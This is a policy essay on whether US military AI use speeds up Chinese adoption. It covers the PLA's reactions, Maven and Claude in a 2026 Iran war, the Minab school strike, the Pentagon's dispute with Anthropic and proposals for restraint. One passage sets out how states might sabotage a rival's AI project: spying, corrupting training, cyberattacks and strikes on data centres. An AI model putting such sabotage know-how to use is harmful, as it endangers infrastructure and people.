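In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to keep America's military lead through robotics, autonomous systems and AI. In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Both events attracted a lot of attention in the PLA although neither was a first use, which shows how much a rival's example can matter before anyone uses a weapon.

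*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Officers, defence engineers and academics wrote most of them. Very few appeared before 2015, and a great many appeared soon afterwards. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The most cited article explained how AlphaGo worked and how an army might use the technique. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned in another article that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

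Some of the jump after 2015 may reflect a change in vocabulary, because "intelligentized" warfare was becoming the PLA's preferred term for war with AI. People seeking research funding also have reason to dwell on a foreign threat. The first article, from 1988, already cited American progress to argue that China should "have some sense of urgency".

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) found the same interest in a wider range of Chinese sources. The PLA held high-level seminars on AlphaGo because its strategists thought playing Go resembled commanding an army. Its researchers analysed Deep Green, an American project of the mid-2000s that tried to predict the results of a commander's options. They also took up the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and a human "on the loop", who supervises. The same distinction appears in a Chinese patent for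 controlling several drones at once. Some researchers went beyond the official American position and expected a "singularity", when combat would become too fast for people to take part in each decision. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the PLA's innovation priorities under Xi Jinping.

In July 2017 China's government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion), and to use AI in military command and equipment. *The US Factor* treats the plan as a quick imitation of two reports the Obama White House released the previous year, and cites analysts who found close similarities between the Chinese and American texts.

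The American reports probably influenced how Chinese officials wrote the 2017 plan much more than whether they wrote one. Kania lists a three-year Chinese action plan for AI from May 2016 and a national science plan from August 2016 that also covered AI, both of which came before the White House released its AI research plan in October. Older state research programmes had also funded AI, and the head of the Chinese search company Baidu had been lobbying for a national AI project since 2015. The speech-recognition company iFlytek got its licence to do business with the PLA in February 2014, months before Hagel's announcement. AlphaGo could have had a larger effect than the reports, since its victory came shortly before the May 2016 plan.

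### Maven and Replicator

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). It is difficult to find a Chinese programme that began as a response to it. Maven was too new to have caused much of the AI work that the PLA was doing by November 2017. Kania reports that the PLA was by then researching and testing AI for combining data from different sources, analysing intelligence, controlling swarms of drones and advising commanders. One of its departments had used AI video surveillance from the Chinese company Hikvision to analyse training exercises.

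The Replicator drone programme was an American reaction to China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that its purpose was to keep pace with China. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, judged that the weapons China advertised as autonomous built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. She had suggested in 2017 that the PLA might use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. That would continue a policy from the 1990s, when China responded to American military power by starting to develop "trump card" weapons against weak points in American forces. The policy is much older than American military AI. Replicator gave China little to copy because its deliveries fell far behind schedule.

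### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was a much larger demonstration. The White House said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed from the original project, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one screen. It also suggested which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do the same work.

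Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Klare writes that commanders can have the combined system list targets, rank them by importance, review damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Accounts differ on what Claude itself did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, says Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts could be right if people or other software turned those points into targets. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 came from AI and how many from lists planners prepared before the war.

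Israel, also a democracy, used the AI system Lavender to choose targets in Gaza before the United States used AI for this. The American use was new because it put a language model inside the command system of a very large air campaign.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Another UN document mentioned reports of at least 168 dead.

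The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military database. In March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were giving Bloomberg a fuller account, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian harm specialists never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

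These accounts are mostly consistent. People had failed to correct the outdated record, software put it on a target list, and people approved the list without catching the mistake. Maven had cut the work on such lists from hours to minutes, which may have left less time for checking. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so AI's role remains in dispute.

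### What did Chinese writers conclude?

Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that an April commentary in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, treated the Iran war as proof that military AI works. The commentary called it the first war in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from intelligence to damage assessment. It concluded that rapid adoption was "inevitable" and that the PLA needed it to gain the advantage in future wars.

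Chinese military researchers also drew more specific lessons. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), by the retired US Army officer Tye Graham, collects them:

- Kuang Lasheng, of the Academy of Military Science, argued that American AI could work so fast because spies, sensors and rehearsals had supplied it with data for years. He warned that algorithms produce little of value from outdated information.
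- Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology studied how Maven combined intelligence, ranked targets and planned routes.
- A think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security argued that commercial data centres become physical targets once an army depends on AI.

The American campaign gave China information about how to use AI in war and how to fight an army that uses it. Chinese researchers got most of what they needed from newspapers and official briefings.

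Condemnation of the Minab strike came through other outlets. In September, Chinese state television reported the American findings about outdated images and excessive trust in Maven, in an item carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). It attributed the findings to American media and stayed close to their reports. Two academics at Sichuan University went further in the provincial outlet Chuanguan News (川观新闻, 2026), writing that AI itself had misjudged the school as a high-threat target and that 168 girls had died. The UN mission counted fewer dead in total, including boys and adults. But most of the academics' article explains how much faster Maven made the Americans and how much computing power it needed. They conclude that the great powers will compete both in military AI and in writing its rules.

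This resembles China's response to the Pentagon's fake accounts. Chinese writers took the American example as evidence of what works and as a warning about falling behind. Nobody in these publications argues that the American strikes entitle China to choose targets with AI, so the strikes served more as a demonstration than as a precedent.

### Has the PLA itself changed?

It is too early to tell, and the evidence is thin. Graham writes that the articles do not prove that the PLA has changed its doctrine, organisation or purchases because of the Iran war. He thinks the war mostly reinforced ideas the PLA already had. Before the war, researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering had described a system like Maven, which would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to plan attacks.

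China doesn't publish what it spends on military AI, whereas the two Sichuan academics could cite the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon wanted for AI and computing in 2027. Experts consulted for Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) said the true extent of China's military AI was unclear despite its public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs.

Earlier wars suggest how long a visible change might take. In *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, Kumar (2026) argues that the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed Beijing that its copies of Soviet weapons were obsolete. He traces China's reorganisation into joint regional commands in 2015–16 to the Iraq War. If he is right, the reform prompted by the American invasion in 2003 took more than twelve years to finish. The PLA's full response to the Iran war is unlikely to be visible within nine months, so a lack of visible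 change so far is weak evidence that there will be none.

### Did China copy American rules?

American rules on military AI could also serve as an example. *The US Factor* argues that China watches American policies so closely that good American practice could spread through imitation. The record of such imitation is mostly discouraging.

The oldest rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. It allows autonomous weapons but requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and requires senior officials to review most such weapons before the armed forces can acquire them. China has published no equivalent. At UN talks in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can switch off once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.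 It would not cover the radar-hunting drones that China already had.

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration of voluntary principles for the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, many of them American allies. In November 2023, Bajak reported that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not. Like the pledge on anti-satellite tests, the declaration attracted states that Washington had little reason to fear.

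Control of nuclear weapons is the exception. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them. In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control such decisions. China accepted an American position within about two years, without any threat of sanctions, but it already had its own reasons to do so. Kania had described how the Communist Party keeps authority over nuclear missiles at the very top and distrusts delegation to subordinates or machines. Neither side could check the other's command system, so the statement is close to what Patell and Guest call cheap talk. It may still be useful as a shared rule that neither government wants to break.

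It did not lead quickly to agreement on anything else. In June, Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said a global convention was unrealistic for now (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force and that AI must stay out of nuclear command. He suggested that China and the United States discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds defined by scientists. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, urged the two countries to lead on rules instead of waiting for Europe.

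Defence officials from many countries raised similar fears at the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, in September. But *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) reports that the two governments were still divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear ones.

A week later Trump received Xi at the White House. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the meeting launched a dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up a safety channel and, according to the White House, to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) adds that they would discuss a way to notify each other of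 incidents. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" and Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is", but none of this limits what either military may build.

By then the United States was also a less convincing example of restraint. It had barred Anthropic from military work for refusing to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had turned to OpenAI and others. The Sichuan academics described the dispute and concluded that one company's withdrawal could not stop the militarisation of AI.

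### Would China have built these systems anyway?

China would probably have pursued military AI without the American moves, and the best evidence predates them. Before the Third Offset had any results to show, China already had state AI research, a military supplier in speech recognition and decades of investment in drones and missiles. Its companies were also close to the frontier. Baidu's head of research claimed that its software had surpassed people at recognising spoken Chinese in 2015, a year before Microsoft announced a similar result for English.

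The PLA had reasons to pursue military AI that did not depend on American AI. It wanted to threaten American carriers. It also lacked combat experience and thought AI could make its war games more realistic. Kania also suggests that its commanders, who often distrust subordinates and bypass them when issuing orders, might see AI as a way around weak officers.

The case for American influence rests on timing. Chinese interest in military AI rose steeply within two years of Hagel's speech, and Chinese writers cited American progress as the reason to hurry. Even if some of them were only using the threat to win funding, as Soviet biologists had, they may have succeeded. Without the Third Offset and AlphaGo, Chinese commanders would probably have noticed within a year or two what Baidu and iFlytek could do. It seems plausible that these events sped up the PLA's research by up to two years and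 the national AI plan by a few months.

Researchers can't yet estimate how much American military AI has sped up Chinese AI targeting, because China is not known to have used AI targeting in a war. If the American campaign against Iran has an effect soon, it will probably be to shift the Chinese programme's priorities towards more computing power, fresher data on likely targets, and plans to attack the data centres that an American campaign would depend on.

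## When is going first worth it, and is "if we don't, they will" a good argument?

A rival may be bound to develop a tool eventually and still get there sooner because of someone else's example, as China seems to have done with military AI. A government deciding whether to use a new tool needs to know both things. "If we don't, they will" covers only whether the rival will get there. To become an argument for going first, it needs three premises:

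1. Rivals will use the tool whatever we do.
2. Our use won't make them use it sooner or more harmfully.
3. Waiting costs us something.

People who argue "if we don't, they will" usually defend the claim that rivals will use the tool anyway, and history mostly supports them. Iran was hacking before anyone found Stuxnet, and Russia was tapping its own networks long before Snowden's leaks. But a democracy's use of a tool could still affect how its rivals use it.

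| Channel | Premise it attacks | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Our use won't hasten theirs | Iranians wiped Saudi Aramco's computers four months after someone wiped those of Iran's oil industry |
| Retaliation | Our use won't hasten theirs | The NSA linked Iran's attacks on American banks to Western action against its nuclear programme |
| Tool capture | Our use won't make theirs worse | WannaCry and NotPetya spread with leaked NSA code |
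| Precedent | Our use won't make theirs worse | Allies adopted the looser American reading of "imminent", though rivals hardly did |
| Supply | They will use it anyway | Few states had armed drones until China and Turkey sold them |

"If we don't, they will" rests on the unstated premise that our use doesn't affect theirs, and most of the channels give reasons to doubt it. Supply matters mainly for countries that buy these tools, since Russia and China can build most of them themselves. None of the channels shows that a government would lose little by waiting. That depends on whether the tool works, and Western fake accounts drew so few followers that a government that had waited to use them would have lost very little.

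### How much acceleration is too much?

A simple model shows how the premises fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $b$ be what the first user gains each year while it alone has the tool, and $L$ the number of years that lead lasts. Let $h$ be the harm that the rival's use does each year, $A$ the acceleration in years, and $s$ the one-off cost to the first user's alliances, legal standing and trust at home. Going first pays only if

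$$bL > hA + s$$

The rival's use counts for only $A$ years because any later harm would have come anyway.

Take $b = 10$, $L = 2$, $h = 8$ and $s = 2$. If going first brings the rival's use forward by one year ($A = 1$), the first user gains 20 and loses 10, so going first is worth it. If it brings the rival's use forward by four years, the gain is still 20 but the loss is 34. The gain and loss are equal at two and a quarter years. "If we don't, they will" assumes that $A$ is zero, which leaves a loss of only 2 and makes almost any useful tool worth using first.

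Iran's first destructive attack abroad plausibly came between a few months and three years earlier than it otherwise would have. With these numbers, whether going first is worth it depends on where in that range the true figure lies.

Accelerating the rival's adoption also shortens the lead. In the four-year example, the rival follows after two years but would otherwise have needed six. A government that believed "if we don't, they will" would expect six years alone with the tool and a net gain of 58, but it would end up with a net loss of 14.

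The formula leaves out two things that could change the answer. First, captured code or a bad precedent can make a rival's use permanently worse, as well as earlier. If that raised the yearly harm from 8 to 9, the extra harm over ten years would be 10, as much as the whole loss in the one-year example. Second, a government that waits may face a rival that has the tool when it does not, and rich militaries at peace are slow to catch up. The government can reduce this risk by building and testing a tool without using it, but China's reaction to the Third Offset shows that a rival may speed up when it sees the preparations.

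### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. In a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't do quite what people intend. Under the new clause, according to Defense One (2026), AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force.

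Hegseth's case is strongest where both sides can get similar models. If Chinese laboratories can download, query or distil American AI, the US military gains little from the American lead unless it adopts the models quickly, and holding back may not slow China at all. But Hegseth did not consider whether American speed would make rivals move faster too. Chinese military writers learned things about targeting from the Iran war that they could not have learned by downloading a model.

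The Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024, and in the autumn of 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

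Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help with research to improve them.

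Hegseth answered by applying "if we don't, they will" to companies, telling Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon did turn to OpenAI and others, so Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI from the American military, and it is hard to see how it could have delayed a rival. It also wasn't the kind of restraint that matters for rivals, because the state itself had not decided to hold back. The refusal might have had more effect if other suppliers had joined in. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

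The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), said that, as far as it knew, the limits had not affected a single government mission. If both are right, the limits had little effect on the Pentagon, and the dispute was mostly about who sets them.

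Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best argument for the Pentagon on that question. He objects that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Commanders do need to know that their software will work, and voters elect the government, not Anthropic. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying from another supplier, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

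### What the courts decided

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August the California court set aside one label. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The contract's limits were only promises by the customer, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

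On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which was issued under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They reasoned that Anthropic keeps shaping how Claude behaves because it trains each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

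On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But if the September ruling stands, suppliers will find it riskier to impose their own limits, which leaves the matter to Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on both over the summer. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to write protections into the 2027 defence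 bill. Rivals could read a law, and a later administration would find it harder to undo than a contract or a Pentagon directive.

### Which uses should democracies rule out?

Amodei had argued for limits before the dispute became public. In a January 2026 essay, which the California court quotes, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

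"If we don't, they will" is a weak argument for domestic surveillance, because what rivals do barely matters there. China's surveillance of its own citizens gives the United States no military reason to watch Americans. In the model, the gain $b$ over a rival is close to zero and the loss of domestic trust $s$ is large, so the case against going first holds even if acceleration is zero.

The limit on autonomous weapons is weaker because it rests mainly on reliability. It will lapse if the models improve, and a rival may not wait for that. Russia has probably already sent out drones that choose their own targets. Amodei wanted "proper guardrails" as well as better models, but he allowed that a democracy might one day need such weapons. Refusing to supply Claude also does little to stop anyone building them, since a model that large won't run on a small drone.

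These limits would do little to influence rivals in any case. They allowed Claude to help with operational planning, and Claude was part of the Maven system that Chinese military writers studied during the Iran war. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and he meant his limits to protect people at home and soldiers in the field, not to slow China by example.

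### Would a rival wait to be overtaken?

The formula assumes that a rival responds by using the tool itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would respond differently if the prize were large enough. If a state tried to dominate everyone else by being the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

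A rival could start by spying on the developers. It could then secretly damage the model during training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Above-ground data centres can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building underground could take three to five times as long. The first user expects an enormous $b$, but a rival's sabotage would cut $L$ to zero. The argument is therefore a serious objection to any plan to race for a monopoly, because such a plan needs rivals to accept being overtaken. They might fear a loss of control of the AI as much as they fear losing to the state that built it.

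The historical evidence for sabotage is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both show that frightened people consider such attacks, but neither attack took place. Their example of actual sabotage is Stuxnet, which at best delayed Iran's programme. China is not known to have attacked an American data centre to stop a training run. So far it has responded to the American lead by building, buying and distilling models. It may turn to sabotage if its leaders believe a decisive American advantage is near, but they would have to recognise it in time, and training a dangerous model may look much like training an ordinary one.

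The threat of sabotage also isn't a reason to avoid using ordinary military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want democracies to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to make sure they can build drones domestically.

### Holding back only if others do

If waiting alone is risky and racing is dangerous, the obvious alternative is for both sides to wait together. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) agrees with the Pentagon that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. He is concerned with the development of very dangerous AI rather than any single use of it. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would get round the limit.

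Barnett's proposal is plausible because governments can count chips more easily than they can judge a rival's intentions. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. He also has a good reason to want action before a model becomes dangerous. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

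The limit would weaken with time, though, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At tenfold, a model of the same ability would need a hundredth as much computing power after two years and might fall below the limit. Barnett would therefore restrict research too, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

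Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Like supporters of a voluntary halt, they want states to inspect each other's AI projects, but they expect the threat of sabotage to be what persuades a rival to agree. History gives them some support. China kept the 2015 hacking agreement for a while under threat of sanctions, whereas the Soviet Union cheated on a biological weapons ban that had no inspections.

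A government could also, without a treaty, build and test a tool but use it only after a rival does. In the illustrative model, the government would give up a gain of 20 to avoid a loss of 10 or 34, so this policy makes sense when the rival is far from using the tool and an example would help it a great deal. The policy makes less sense for persuasive AI, which rivals were already using by 2024, though the gain from going first also seems small there.

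A policy of waiting until a rival uses a tool first works only if the government can tell when the rival has done so. Nobody is sure which state first used AI for persuasion, or whether any army has let a drone choose a person to kill. Officials who promised to wait could spend years arguing whether the other side had already started, and those who wanted to use the tool would have a reason to say it had.
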